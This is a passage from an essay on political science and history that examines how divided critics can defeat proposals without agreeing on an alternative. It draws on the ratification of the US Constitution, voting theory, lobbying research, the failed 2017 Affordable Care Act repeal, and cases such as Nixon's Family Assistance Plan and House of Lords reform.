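Smith soon suspected that he had trusted the Federalists too much, and in January 1789 he called their promises "mere illusions". Most Federalists campaigned against any amendments in the first federal elections. Madison became the exception while running for the House in a district full of Antifederalists, which Henry had drawn to defeat him. He told a local Baptist minister that Congress was a safer source of amendments than a convention. Labunski concludes that Madison proposed the Bill of Rights mainly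 to prevent a second convention. In a letter to Jefferson, Madison described friends of the Constitution who wanted more protection for liberty but no reduction in the powers the states had transferred to the federal government.

Virginia's application for a convention reached the House on 5 May 1789 and New York's the next day, and the House filed both. On 8 June Madison presented his own amendments, which ended any real chance of a convention. Congress sent twelve amendments to the states that September, and by the end of 1791 the states had ratified ten of them, known as the Bill of Rights.

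These ten amendments gave the critics only part of what they had asked for. Virginia's convention had recommended forty amendments, according to the Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Virginia Calls a Second Constitutional Convention* (2024). Twenty formed a declaration of rights, and the other twenty would have changed the structure of the government. Congress accepted much of the declaration and very little of the rest. One of the twelve amendments it sent to the states would have enlarged the House of Representatives, but too few states ratified it.

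Congress left out structural changes that many of the critics agreed on. Liberty Fund's *Amendments recommended by the Several State Conventions* shows that Massachusetts, South Carolina, New Hampshire, Virginia, New York and North Carolina all wanted to limit Congress's power to levy direct taxes, to limit its power over elections, and to reserve to the states the powers that the Constitution did not delegate. Congress granted the reservation of powers in the Tenth Amendment, but without the word "expressly" that several states had wanted. The other two were among the most widely shared demands in the country, but the House voted them down because the Federalists controlled Congress and did not want to weaken it.

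The critics therefore fared very differently. Michael Faber, a political scientist whose book *An Anti-Federalist Constitution* is the subject of the Claremont review, divides them into those who feared for individual rights, those who wanted to protect the state governments from a consolidated national one, and those who wanted the people to rule more directly. The rights group got most of what it had asked for. The defenders of the states got the Tenth Amendment but not the limits on taxation that would have given it force. The democrats got neither a larger House nor compulsory rotation in office. Someone who had voted yes in exchange for recommendations had therefore done well if he cared mainly about jury trials, but not if his main concern was taxes.

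### Did the Antifederalists share a doctrine?

Historians have argued since the 1950s about whether the critics had a common position. Kenyon (1955), in *Men of Little Faith*, found a good deal of agreement. Most critics believed that a republic could survive only in a small territory with a fairly uniform population, and they expected any distant government to abuse its power. She thought their arguments were so similar from state to state that she counted this, with some irony, as evidence of the unity that made a national government possible.

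Kenyon was much less impressed by their remedies, which she called "not numerous". She writes that the main structural changes the Antifederalists wanted were a considerably larger House, a separate council to advise the president, limits on the terms of presidents and senators, and a power for states to recall their senators. One constitution could have contained all of these changes, but Madison had noticed that supporters of a council disagreed about its size and about who should appoint it. On Kenyon's evidence, he was wrong that no two critics shared an objection, but he had a better case when he said that they had little to replace the Constitution with.

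Herbert Storing's 1981 study, *What the Anti-Federalists Were For*, took their principles more seriously than Kenyon had. Storing found that most Antifederalists wanted to keep small, self-governing republics and also wanted a lasting union, but never worked out how to have both. Madison's critics contradicted one another, but this tension lay within a view that many of them shared. In *Introduction to the Antifederalists*, Lloyd writes that Kenyon presents the Antifederalists as coherent but irrelevant, while Storing presents them as incoherent but relevant. Lloyd considers them both coherent and relevant.

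The Bill of Rights Institute's *Were the Anti-Federalists Unduly Suspicious or Insightful Political Thinkers?* answers Madison with a list of commitments the Anti-Federalists shared, including a clear separation of powers, an explicit division of power between nation and states, and a bill of rights. The bill of rights is its best example, since critics were asking for one before the first *Federalist* essay appeared. Separation of powers is a weaker example, because the Federalists claimed to believe in it too. The critics could agree on all these principles without agreeing on a rival plan.

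Saul Cornell doubts that one doctrine can describe everyone who opposed the Constitution. In an article that led to his 1999 book *The Other Founders*, he separates the ideas of the Antifederalist elite from those of ordinary opponents. A wealthy Virginia planter and a farmer in western Pennsylvania could both object to a distant government but want very different things from their own states. Cornell's reading supports Madison's claim that the opposition was divided, but not his suggestion that the critics were confused.

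Pauline Maier's *Ratification* (2010) follows the debates state by state and mostly avoids the word "Antifederalist", a label the Constitution's supporters gave their opponents. Many of the people given that label wanted the Constitution with amendments. If Maier is right, Madison was demanding a single alternative from people who had never been a party, some of whom had views closer to his than to Henry's.

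In *The Strategy of Rhetoric* (1996), the political scientist William Riker studied the contest as a campaign and found that both sides relied heavily on warnings. Federalists warned of the dangers of keeping the Confederation, and their opponents warned of the threat to liberty. Such a campaign gives critics a reason to use whatever alarms each audience. In Kenyon's examples, one critic feared that the Pope might become president, and another that Congress might choose to meet in Peking. The variety in Madison's catalogue may therefore reflect how the critics sought votes more than what they would have accepted. Riker's account also helps explain why they wrote so few detailed proposals, since these would have given the Federalists something to attack.

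Faber's book disputes Madison most strongly. It argues that the critics' objections gradually converged, and it ends with the constitution they might have written. The Claremont reviewer replies that they never produced a single national programme. He also objects that Faber's constitution stops counting slaves when it allots House seats, yet gives each Southern state the same share of the first House as the real Constitution did. Southern Antifederalists would hardly have agreed to lose the seats that counting slaves gave them, so a real convention would have had to settle a dispute that Faber could leave open.

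## Why a proposal can fail when no alternative could pass

The American Antifederalists lost partly because staying outside the Union looked worse with every state that joined. In an ordinary legislature, a failed bill usually leaves the current law in force, so critics who agree only on opposing the bill have a better chance of defeating it than the Antifederalists had of defeating the Constitution.

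Suppose a legislature of 100 members considers three plans. Forty members back plan A, 20 back plan B, 18 back plan C, and 22 want no change. Each group prefers the status quo to any plan but its own. Plan A loses by 60 votes to 40, plan B by 80 to 20, and plan C by 82 to 18. The law stays as it is even though 78 members want to change it. Every member voted for the option he or she preferred each time, so nobody was being obstructive or confused.

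The outcome depends on how the supporters of B and C rank plan A against the status quo. If the 20 who want B prefer A to no reform, A passes by 60 to 40. If the 18 who want C do too, it passes by 78 to 22. A poll showing that 78 per cent want reform could describe any of these legislatures, so it is very weak evidence of whether a particular reform will pass.

The sponsor of plan A needs 11 more votes. If she adds a clause that wins over the 18 supporters of C and loses none of her own 40, the amended plan passes by 58 to 42. It would still pass with 51 votes if she lost seven of the 40, but losing eight would produce a tie, and a tied motion normally fails. The 22 who want no change can therefore stop her by persuading the 18 that the clause is worthless, or by persuading eight of her own supporters that it concedes too much.

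### A coalition of minorities

Opponents don't need a rival plan to defeat a proposal. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs described how a party out of office can side with the minority on every issue and beat a government that always sides with the majority. This works if more than half the voters are in the minority on some issue and care more about that issue than about all the issues on which they agree with the majority. Downs called the result a "coalition of minorities".

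A bill with several clauses is open to the same attack. Suppose a 100-member legislature is voting on a bill with five clauses, and a different group of 12 members dislikes each clause. If each of these members would reject the whole bill over that single clause, 60 vote no, even though 88 members support each clause. Unlike Downs's challenger, who had to promise each minority something, the bill's opponents only have to make sure that each group has read the clause it dislikes.

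The bill fails because the groups do not overlap. If the same 12 members disliked all five clauses, it would pass by 88 to 12. If objecting to one clause made a member neither more nor less likely to object to another, about 53 members would have no objection (0.88^5 is roughly 0.53) and the bill would just pass. A sixth clause that 12 members disliked would reduce the 53 to about 46 and defeat the bill. Long bills are therefore more likely than short ones to fail this way, unless the extra clauses also win votes.

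The example also assumes that all 60 feel very strongly about the clause they dislike. A member who likes four clauses and dislikes the fifth would normally weigh them and might well vote yes. Someone might reject a health bill because it pays for abortions, but would be much less likely to reject it over a reporting deadline.

The sponsor can get this bill passed by dropping any one clause, which wins over 12 members and gives her 52 votes, as long as no more than one of her original 40 leaves. She could also ask for a separate vote on each clause. If members judged each clause on its merits, all five would pass by 88 to 12, and the legislature would enact the full package, which 60 members think is worse than nothing. Separate votes would not have helped plan A, because A, B and C are rival plans and each loses to the status quo by itself.

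### Majorities that run in a circle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician of the eighteenth century, showed that a group can have no consistent majority preference even when each of its members is perfectly consistent. A small example, adapted from one in Romer and Rosenthal, involves a town that must demolish its old bridge if it wants to build a new one. Three voters rank the options:

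| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioner | Old bridge | Modest new bridge | Grand new bridge |
| Shopkeeper | Modest new bridge | Grand new bridge | Old bridge |
| Haulier | Grand new bridge | Old bridge | Modest new bridge |

The haulier ranks the modest bridge last because he thinks that once the town has built it, nobody will pay for a grand one. The pensioner and the haulier prefer the old bridge to the modest one, so the old bridge wins that vote two to one. The modest bridge beats the grand one because the pensioner and the shopkeeper prefer it. But the grand bridge beats the old one because the shopkeeper and the haulier prefer it. Whichever option the town chooses, two of the three voters would prefer a different one.

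The order of voting then decides the result. If the town first chooses between the two new designs and then compares the winner with the old bridge, the modest design wins the first vote but loses the second, so the town builds nothing. If the highway department instead proposes the grand bridge and allows no amendments, the proposal passes.

In both the town's vote on the modest bridge and the legislature's vote on plan A, a majority rejected the proposal without agreeing on another. But one plan in the town could have beaten the status quo in a direct vote, while the status quo beats every plan in the legislature. An observer cannot tell the two cases apart from the vote on the original proposal, because it does not show how the alternatives would have done against the status quo.

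In the original example, each voter had an ideal amount to spend on the new bridge and liked other amounts less the further they were from it. Preferences like these normally prevent cycles, because the middle voter's favourite beats everything else. The option of keeping the old bridge changed this. If the old bridge was bad enough, the middle voter's design still won. If it was somewhat better, the two outer voters both preferred it to that design, and majority preferences formed a cycle. If it was better still, it beat every new design. A moderate proposal can therefore lose support from both ends simply because the existing arrangement has become more tolerable.

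### Veto players and supermajorities

Most national laws need the consent of more than one body. Tsebelis calls the people and bodies whose consent a change requires "veto players", and these include collective ones such as a legislative chamber. Under the definition in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, a collective veto player agrees by majority rule. The 60 members who voted against plan A are therefore enough for their chamber to veto it. A president who wants to bargain with that chamber can learn what it will reject but may have great difficulty finding out what it would accept.

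Veto players can be unable to agree on a change even if each has clear views. Suppose a rule's strictness runs from 0 to 10 and the current rule is at 5. The House would like 7, the president 6 and the Senate 4, and each will accept any rule at least as close to its ideal as the current one. The House will therefore accept anything from 5 to 9, the president 5 to 7, and the Senate 3 to 5. All three would prefer a different rule, but 5 is the only point in all three ranges.

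Tsebelis calls the set of outcomes that can replace the status quo its *winset*. Adding a veto player can shrink the winset or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. A worse status quo can enlarge it. If new technology weakened the old rule so much that it was effectively at 1, the Senate would accept anything up to 7, and the president and the House would accept even more. The three could then agree on any rule between 1 and 7 without changing their minds about the ideal rule.

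A supermajority requirement makes blocking easier. In the United States Senate, ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can stop a bill that 59 support. The amended plan A, with 58 votes, would fail there. The sponsor of the five-clause bill would have to drop two clauses instead of one, because she would have 52 votes with four clauses and 64 with three.

The same rule also protects a much wider range of existing laws. Imagine the 100 members in a line, from the one who wants the weakest law to the one who wants the strictest. Under simple majority rule, the status quo is safe from small changes in either direction only if it lies between the ideals of the 50th and 51st members. If a change needs 60 votes, any law from the 41st member's ideal to the 60th's is safe. This protects whichever law is already in force, weak or strict, so a strict law passed now could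 be hard to correct later.

### Take it or leave it

A sponsor can also win votes without amending her plan if rejecting it becomes less attractive. Romer and Rosenthal's voter, who wanted to spend 100, would accept up to 200 if rejecting the proposal meant spending nothing. Similarly, if the existing law were about to expire, and the 20 supporters of B feared its expiry more than they disliked A, A would pass by 60 to 40 without anyone's opinion of it improving.

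The proposer has this power only with a monopoly on proposals. If any voter could move an amendment, one who wanted to spend 100 could propose that instead of having to choose between 200 and nothing. Critics who cannot agree on an amendment restore that monopoly. Their disagreement therefore helps a sponsor when the fall-back is bad, although it hurt the sponsor of plan A when the fall-back was comfortable.

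Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if a school board can levy some tax without asking them, though they admit this seems perverse. Otherwise a "no" vote may leave the schools with no money, and the board can use that prospect to pass a very large budget. They apply the same reasoning to a 1976 Senate bill that would have required federal programmes to obtain new budget authority at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to get rid of outdated programmes, but Romer and Rosenthal warned that if a majority in Congress could not accept a programme's budget falling to zero, the agency running it might get more money.

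Before 1987, the fall-back spending after a "no" vote in Oregon school districts was often zero or very low. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that the safety net sharply limited school boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fall-back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although a school budget is much simpler than most legislation because it is a single number that one board proposes and nobody can amend.

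### How often division explains failure

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) provides the best evidence on how these conflicts unfold in Washington. Earlier research had tended to concentrate on famous fights, so the researchers drew a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on. They selected organisations from federal disclosure reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

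| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

They then sorted the people involved into "sides", each consisting of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. Exactly one side defended the status quo on 67 of the 98 issues, and more than one did on only six. Supporters of change divided more often, with two or more sides seeking different changes on 22 issues. Baumgartner and colleagues think opponents have a strong incentive to form a single "kill-it" side. A group that wants to stop a bill can join anyone else who wants to stop it, but a group that wants a particular reform can't easily join people who want a different one.

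For example, Representative John McHugh, a Republican, drafted a bill to give the United States Postal Service more freedom to develop new products while controlling increases in its basic rates. Bulk mailers, Federal Express and some small newspapers supported the bill, and his subcommittee approved it. United Parcel Service opposed it because it thought the postal service already had unfair advantages. Some Republicans on the full committee wanted privatisation instead, and the Democrats had decided to block any bill that might give the committee's Republican chairman a success. The bill went no further. A concession to United Parcel Service would not have satisfied the Republicans who wanted privatisation, and no change to the text could have met the Democrats' objection.

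The most divided issue in the sample was the sale of prescription drugs over the internet, which had seven sides. Three wanted different kinds of regulation. Two thought the states, or existing federal law with some voluntary measures, could deal with the problem. The other two offered no solution and wanted only to protect their own interests. A bipartisan compromise appeared just before Congress adjourned for the 2000 elections, and similar bills followed in the next two Congresses, but Congress never acted on any of them.

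Yet Baumgartner and colleagues deny that such splintering causes most stalemates. Seventy-five of their 98 issues had only one or two sides. Even if the other 23 had all ended without change, they would account for fewer than half of the 58 failures. Lack of attention was a more common obstacle. Seventeen issues had only one side, and the absence of organised opponents was a sign that a proposal would probably fail, because people who disliked it did not bother to fight something they could see was going nowhere. Nobody campaigned against the Pentagon's plan to upgrade its Chinook helicopters, but it received no funding during the study.

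The count of sides may understate how divided the opponents were. Labour unions, environmentalists, farm interests and human rights groups opposed permanent normal trade relations with China for very different reasons, but they were counted as one side. A group that would prefer some other reform but lobbies only to defeat the current bill would also appear to defend the status quo. Even so, hidden divisions would not explain most failures, because many of the failed proposals never attracted enough interest for anyone to divide over them.

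Opponents who only want to kill a proposal do not always win. The China bill, for example, passed with President Clinton's backing. In a statistical model fitted by Baumgartner and colleagues, defenders of the status quo had an 88 per cent chance of keeping it for two years when the administration was not pushing for change, and a 29 per cent chance when it was. The second figure rests on few cases, because the administration actively sought change on only 12 issues. Resources explain under 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns, according to the publisher's synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*.

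### Lobbying against and lobbying for

In a 2012 article on what she called negative lobbying, the political scientist Amy McKay concluded that lobbying against a proposal has more effect than lobbying for one. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a similar finding from research on the American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, which passed the House but never came to a vote in the Senate. Lobbying by firms that expected to lose money from the bill was significantly more effective than lobbying by firms that expected to gain.

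It is hard to know how far to trust such comparisons. *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity* (McKay and Webb, 2018) used interviews with 776 lobbyists from 1983 and 1984 and found that groups adjusted their lobbying to fit the president's stated preferences and had no significant additional effect on whether a policy passed. If lobbyists tend to join the side that is likely to win, a side's large number of lobbyists may result from its strength rather than cause it.

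A literature review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, puts only 70 per cent confidence on the claim that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it. Another review posted there, *The challenges with measuring the impact of lobbying*, examines whether one can estimate from published studies how much lobbying improves a proposal's chances. Its authors say they do not know the best way to measure this.

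Neither Baumgartner's study nor McKay's can show that lobbying defeated a proposal that would otherwise have passed, because groups may stay out of fights they expect to lose. Both studies also record which side a group took, not how it would choose if its only options were the bill and the existing law. The samples come from the 1980s and the years around 2000, when the parties in Congress were less polarised than they are now.

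### The failed repeal of 2017

Supporters of the Affordable Care Act, which expanded health insurance in the United States, needed 60 votes in the Senate in December 2009 and got exactly 60. The 60 included senators who had wanted a public insurance scheme and others who would not vote for a bill that contained one. Once the law took effect, its critics needed a majority for something else.

In January 2017, Republicans appeared to have the votes to repeal the Affordable Care Act, as they had promised for nearly seven years. They held the presidency, the House and 52 seats in the Senate. They used a budget procedure called reconciliation, which allows a bill to pass the Senate by a simple majority. Because the vice president could break a tie, they could pass a bill even if two of their own senators voted against it.

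In March the House leadership withdrew its first bill. Members of the conservative Freedom Caucus thought it kept too much of the existing law, while some moderates feared that too many people would lose their insurance. The leaders then added an amendment letting states opt out of some of the law's requirements, which won over most of the Freedom Caucus. A second amendment provided more money for people with existing illnesses and brought back a few moderates. Although the two groups had opposite objections, just enough members of each accepted the amended bill for it to pass on 4 May, by 217 to 213.

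The Senate's leaders could not do the same. In July they put three versions to a vote:

| Date | Version | Vote | Republicans against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | Repeal with a replacement | 43–57 | 9 |
| 26 July | Repeal of the main provisions, with no replacement | 45–55 | 7 |
| 28 July | "Skinny" repeal of the insurance mandates and a few other provisions | 49–51 | 3 |

The first version needed 60 votes because it had not met all the conditions for reconciliation, but it did not get even a simple majority. Six of the nine Republicans who voted against it voted the next day for the second version, repeal without a replacement. They included Rand Paul and Mike Lee, who had complained that the first version kept too much of the law. Four of the seven Republicans who opposed the second version had voted for the first. Only Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Dean Heller voted against both.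 Thirteen of the 52 Republicans rejected at least one version, but ten of them voted for the other.

The third version was an attempt to find something nearly all of them could accept. Collins, Murkowski and John McCain voted no, and it failed. Some of the 49 who voted yes did not want it to become law as it stood. They saw it as a way to start negotiations with the House, and they had asked for an assurance that the House would not simply pass it. Some of the votes for the skinny repeal were therefore votes to keep looking for an alternative.

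The law also survived for reasons other than division among its critics. All 48 Democrats and allied independents voted no every time, so three Republican defections were enough to defeat a repeal bill. Millions of people had gained insurance since 2010 and could see what they would lose. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that an earlier draft of the Senate's replacement would leave 22 million more people uninsured by 2026. Collins, who objected to the Medicaid cuts, may well have voted no because she preferred the existing law to any repeal her party could have passed, rather than to hold out for a better one.

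But the senators' disagreement kept the Act in force in 2017, much as Madison had joked that the Constitution would last until its critics agreed on another. In 2009, before the Act passed, critics with no common alternative could have blocked it by voting no together. The Republicans did remove one important piece in December 2017, when they passed a tax law that cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Both Collins and Murkowski voted for that law. The repeal of the penalty had failed in July as part of the skinny bill, but it passed once it was attached to tax cuts that almost every Republican senator wanted.

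## Voting against a proposal because it does too little

In 2017 Rand Paul and Mike Lee voted against the Senate's first repeal bill because they thought it did too little, while the Democrats voted against it because they thought it went too far. This is an example of *opposition from both ends*.

Voting against a proposal because it does too little is harder to explain than voting against it because it goes too far, since it means rejecting a step towards what one wants. Suppose rules on an industry can run from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict rules). There are none now, and a bill would set them at 4. A legislator who wants 10 is six points from the bill and ten from the status quo, so she should vote yes. So should everyone whose ideal is above 2, since they are closer to 4 than to 0. If legislators only compared the bill with the status quo on this scale, every no vote would come from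 legislators who want weak rules or none.

### Reasons to reject a step in the right direction

She may hope for a better offer. If the bill fails, its sponsor may propose another at 7, especially if he needs her vote to pass anything.

She may also fear that a law at 4 will stay at 4. After it passes, legislators can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies that have paid to comply with it will resist paying again. Senator Wayne Morse of Oregon, who supported civil rights, voted against the Civil Rights Act of 1957 because he thought it far too weak. But Congress passed much stronger acts in 1964 and 1965, so weak laws do not always prevent strong ones. A related fear is that a modest reform will make a bad institution harder to get rid of by making it look respectable.

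The single scale may be misleading, because a bill can improve one thing and damage another. A federal AI bill with weak safety duties and full preemption might be worth 4 to her for the duties and −6 for overriding stricter state laws. The total of −2 makes it worse than no bill, so she would be right to vote no even if she expected no better bill.

Some legislators vote against a bill in protest. Representative Andy Biggs of Arizona opposed the House's 2017 bill to replace the Affordable Care Act because he had promised voters full repeal. A legislator who has made such a promise may vote no without expecting a better bill to follow, particularly if one vote is unlikely to change the result.

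These motives lead to the same vote, but a sponsor has to respond to each one differently. Moving the bill from 4 to 6 might satisfy a legislator who is bargaining. One who fears a permanent weak law might accept an expiry date, and one who objects to preemption might want only that clause removed. A protester may not want any concession the sponsor can make.

### When holding out pays

Let *v* be what the proposal is worth to her, *b* what the better law is worth, *p* her chance of getting the better law if the proposal fails, and δ the discount factor for having to wait. If the status quo is worth 0, voting no is worth δ*pb* on average, so she should reject the proposal only if δ*pb* is greater than *v*. With *v* = 4, *b* = 10 and δ = 0.9, *p* must be above about 44 per cent.

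She needs better odds to justify voting no if the reversion outcome is worse than the status quo. Suppose things deteriorate to −2 if no better law comes. Voting no is then worth 0.9 × (10*p* − 2(1 − *p*)), and *p* must exceed about 54 per cent.

A long wait raises the threshold further. If the status quo stays at 0 but she discounts by 10 per cent for each year, a five-year wait reduces δ to 0.59, and *p* must exceed 68 per cent. With a nine-year wait, a certain 10 is worth about 3.9 to her today, less than the 4 she turned down.

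The formula favours holding out in one respect, because it assumes that passing a law worth 4 rules out ever getting one worth 10. Suppose legislators have a chance *q* of strengthening the weak law to 10 after the same wait. Voting yes is then worth *v* + δ*q*(*b* − *v*). If *q* is 20 per cent and δ is again 0.9, that comes to 4 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 6 = 5.08, and *p* must exceed 56 per cent for holding out to be the better choice. If *q* equals *p*, voting yes is always better, because she can take the 4 now without reducing her chance of the 10. A good argument for holding out therefore has to show that the weak law would make the strong one less likely, or that it is harmful in itself.

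All this assumes that her vote, or her group's votes, can decide the outcome. If the bill will pass or fail whatever she does, she loses almost nothing by voting against it in protest.

### Detecting opposition from both ends

Political scientists usually estimate how liberal or conservative legislators are from roll calls, the record of how each member voted. The standard models resemble those used to mark exams, which assume that a more able pupil is always more likely to answer a question correctly. The equivalent assumption for a legislature is that the chance of a yes vote either rises or falls steadily from left to right. Lei and Rodriguez (2026) consider the assumption sensible in educational testing but think it might be too restrictive in political science.

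The models therefore tend to place members who vote together close together, even when their reasons are opposite. In 2019 and 2020, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a left-wing Democrat from New York, regularly voted with Republicans against her own party's bills because she thought they were not liberal enough, while the Republicans thought they were too liberal. As a result, DW-NOMINATE, a widely used score, ranked her as one of the most conservative Democrats in the House.

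Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, correct this with a model that other researchers had developed for surveys. It gives each bill a "bliss point", the position on the scale where support is highest, and allows support to decline on both sides of it. The model treats each recorded yes or no as coming from one of four possible responses: no from the left, yes from the left, yes from the right and no from the right.

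Let *d* be how far a member stands to the right of the bliss point, with a negative number for the left. In one of the paper's illustrations, the four responses have the weights 1, e^(*d*+1), e^(2*d*+1) and e^(3*d*). The probability of each response is its weight divided by the sum of all four. Adding the two kinds of yes together gives:

| Member's position | No, from the left | Yes | No, from the right |
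|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units left of the bliss point | 70% | 29% | under 1% |
| At the bliss point | 13% | 73% | 13% |
| 2 units right of the bliss point | under 1% | 29% | 70% |

A no vote on this bill suggests that a member is far from the middle but not in which direction, so the model has to infer the direction from the member's other votes. This makes the model hard to fit, since a member's record may look plausible at either end, and a computer searching for the best answer can get stuck at the wrong one. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery run several linked searches at once. Some move more freely than the search that produces the final estimates and supply it with distant alternatives.

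Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model can also handle ordinary votes, where a bill's bliss point lies beyond all the members' positions and support rises towards that end. When they simulated votes that followed the standard assumption, the two methods' estimates of members' positions had a correlation of 0.999.

They then applied the model to 846 roll calls from 2019 and 2020. It placed Ocasio-Cortez and three allies, known as the Squad, as the most liberal members of the House, while a standard model had rated them as moderates. On nearly 17 per cent of the roll calls, support did not rise or fall steadily across the scale. In both chambers over the seven Congresses from 2007 to early 2021, that share ranged from about one in ten to one in three. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) still treats such votes as a failing of the standard models, with the Squad as the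 usual example.

In a vote early in 2019, Republicans opposed a bill to prevent another partial government shutdown because it had no money for a border wall. Some liberal Democrats opposed it because it did not cut funding for border detention enough. Supreme Court justices have also dissented from the same ruling for different reasons. In 2015 the Court struck down a Maryland tax scheme for discriminating against trade between states. Justices Scalia and Thomas dissented because they thought the constitutional doctrine behind the ruling did not exist. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Kagan, also dissented, but she accepted the doctrine and thought the majority had applied it too strictly.

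If members only compared each bill with the status quo, the standard models would normally be right. The 17 per cent is therefore good evidence that some members do something else, but does not show what. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery leave the explanation open, citing one theory that extreme members rebel to show voters where they stand and another that members hold out for better policy later. Their model also has only one scale. Adding an ordinary second issue to simulated votes did not distort its results, but they accept that some second issues could. For example, if the most extreme members were also the least loyal to their party's leaders, the model might misclassify disloyalty as opposition from both ends.

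The Squad's votes are also weak evidence about how members vote when holding out could defeat a bill. Democrats had about 235 of the 435 House seats, so four members could not block a party bill by themselves.

### Nixon's Family Assistance Plan

In each of the four cases that follow, people who wanted more helped to defeat a proposal. The cases show what these holdouts got afterwards, but four hand-picked cases cannot show how often holding out works. They are well known partly because the proposals failed and the argument went on for years, whereas few people remember a weak bill that failed and came back stronger two months later.

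In August 1969 President Nixon proposed to guarantee a minimum income to families with children. A family of four with no other income would have received $1,600 a year, plus food stamps. Existing aid went to single mothers without work, and the plan would have extended it to poor two-parent families, including those with jobs (Nixon Library, 2023).

The National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented mothers on welfare, wanted $5,500 and campaigned under the slogan "Zap FAP". In the House, a liberal critic called the plan a "feeble and ludicrous response" to poverty, according to Time's *The Congress the Nixon and Mills Bill*. Wilbur Mills, whose committee was responsible for the bill, told members that there would be no other welfare bill that session. The House passed it in April 1970 by 243 to 155.

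The Senate Finance Committee rejected a revised version 10 to 6 that November. Most of the opponents were conservatives, but three liberal Democrats, Eugene McCarthy, Fred Harris and Albert Gore Sr., voted with them. If those three had voted yes, the plan would have gone to the full Senate on a 9 to 7 vote.

Other people who wanted a better plan supported the bill anyway. JTA's *Family Aid Bill Supported by Major Faiths in Historic Joint Statement* reports that Jewish, Catholic and Protestant welfare agencies from New York City appeared together before the committee and asked it to remove the bill's "clear weaknesses" but still approve it.

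Nixon tried again in 1971, and the House passed the new bill too. But the Finance Committee rejected the family plan a second time, and the historian Michelmore writes that the administration eventually disowned it.

The holdouts got much less than they had turned down. In 1972 Congress created a guaranteed income for people who were elderly, blind or disabled, but not for families. A tax credit introduced in 1975 became a large source of help for low-paid parents but gave nothing to those without earnings. In 1996 Congress replaced the old welfare programme with one that limited how long families could receive federal aid. In 2021 Congress paid an allowance to nearly all families with children, whether or not the parents worked, but only for one year.

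Rejecting the plan may still have been reasonable for some of them. If the only possible outcomes had been $1,600, $5,500 and nothing, and δ was 0.9, holding out for $5,500 would have required at least about a 32 per cent chance of getting it. But most states already paid a family of four more than $1,600, including the northern states where the National Welfare Rights Organization was strongest. Its members there feared cuts and disliked the plan's requirement that many recipients accept work or training. The families with most to gain were mostly not the ones campaigning against the plan. In Mississippi, for example, it would have more than tripled the average payment for a family of four, which the administration put at $39 a month.

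### Reform of the House of Lords

In 1969 most members of Britain's House of Lords had inherited their seats, and the Conservatives always had a majority there. Harold Wilson's Labour government introduced the Parliament (No. 2) Bill after talks among the three main parties. Under the bill, peers who inherited their titles in future would not sit in the Lords. Existing hereditary peers could attend for life, but could not vote unless they also received life peerages. The Lords would be able to delay a bill for six months instead of a year, and would lose their veto over orders that ministers make under existing Acts.

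Michael Foot, on the left of the Labour Party, objected that the bill left an unrepresentative chamber with substantial power. The Liberal leader, Jeremy Thorpe, had defended the bill as a temporary measure. In a speech recorded in Hansard (1969), the official record of Parliament, Foot replied that Parliament had also passed the Parliament Act 1911 as a temporary measure, and that this bill might last as long. He expected the Lords to keep most of their powers and to find them easier to use once the bill had made the place "much more respectable".

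Enoch Powell, a Conservative, fought the bill because he wanted the Lords left alone. He thought their authority came from how long they had existed. Wilson observed that even on his own side, the strongest critics were divided between those who preferred to abolish the Lords and those who preferred to leave them as they were.

The bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principles, by 285 to 135. Foot, Powell and their allies then debated it at such length in committee that Wilson withdrew it on 17 April. Hansard records that one MP asked him about the "curious coalition" that had saved the hereditary system. In *The Parliament (No. 2) Bill*, Green (2019) argues that the filibuster was necessary but not sufficient to defeat the bill. Labour had enough MPs to overcome it, but too few of them cared about the bill. Many who were not rebels shared Foot's worry and preferred an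 irrational House of Lords to a reformed one that might challenge the Commons.

Labour rebels immediately asked for a short bill to take away the Lords' powers. Wilson promised nothing, and when an MP asked again in May, he answered that reform might already be law if that MP had not helped to delay it. Labour lost the 1970 general election. By 1975 it was back in office with Foot as employment secretary, and the Conservative majority in the Lords, which the 1969 bill would have ended, held up his trade union bill.

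Most hereditary peers stayed until the House of Lords Act 1999 removed them. The Act left 92 in place, which the Cabinet Office's *Hereditary Peers Bill passes in House of Lords* describes as an interim measure. Parliament did not vote to remove the remaining hereditary peers until March 2026, and some were to stay as life peers under a compromise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lords a-leaving* (2026). The Lords can still delay most bills for about a year and veto ministers' orders. Foot's side therefore got neither abolition nor weaker powers, while the chamber Powell wanted to keep lasted another thirty years.

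Foot's predictions turned out better than the result he got, though. The "interim" arrangement of 1999 lasted for more than 26 years. Meg Russell, a political scientist who studies the House of Lords, found that its members became more confident in challenging governments after most hereditary peers had left. Someone whose priority was a weak second chamber could still have thought the 1969 bill worse than no reform.

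### Australia's republic referendum

In November 1999 Australians voted on replacing the Queen and the governor-general with a president whom two-thirds of the federal parliament would appoint. They rejected it by 54.9 per cent to 45.1. Higley and McAllister (2002), in *Elite division and voter confusion*, used a survey taken just after the referendum to find out which system each side preferred:

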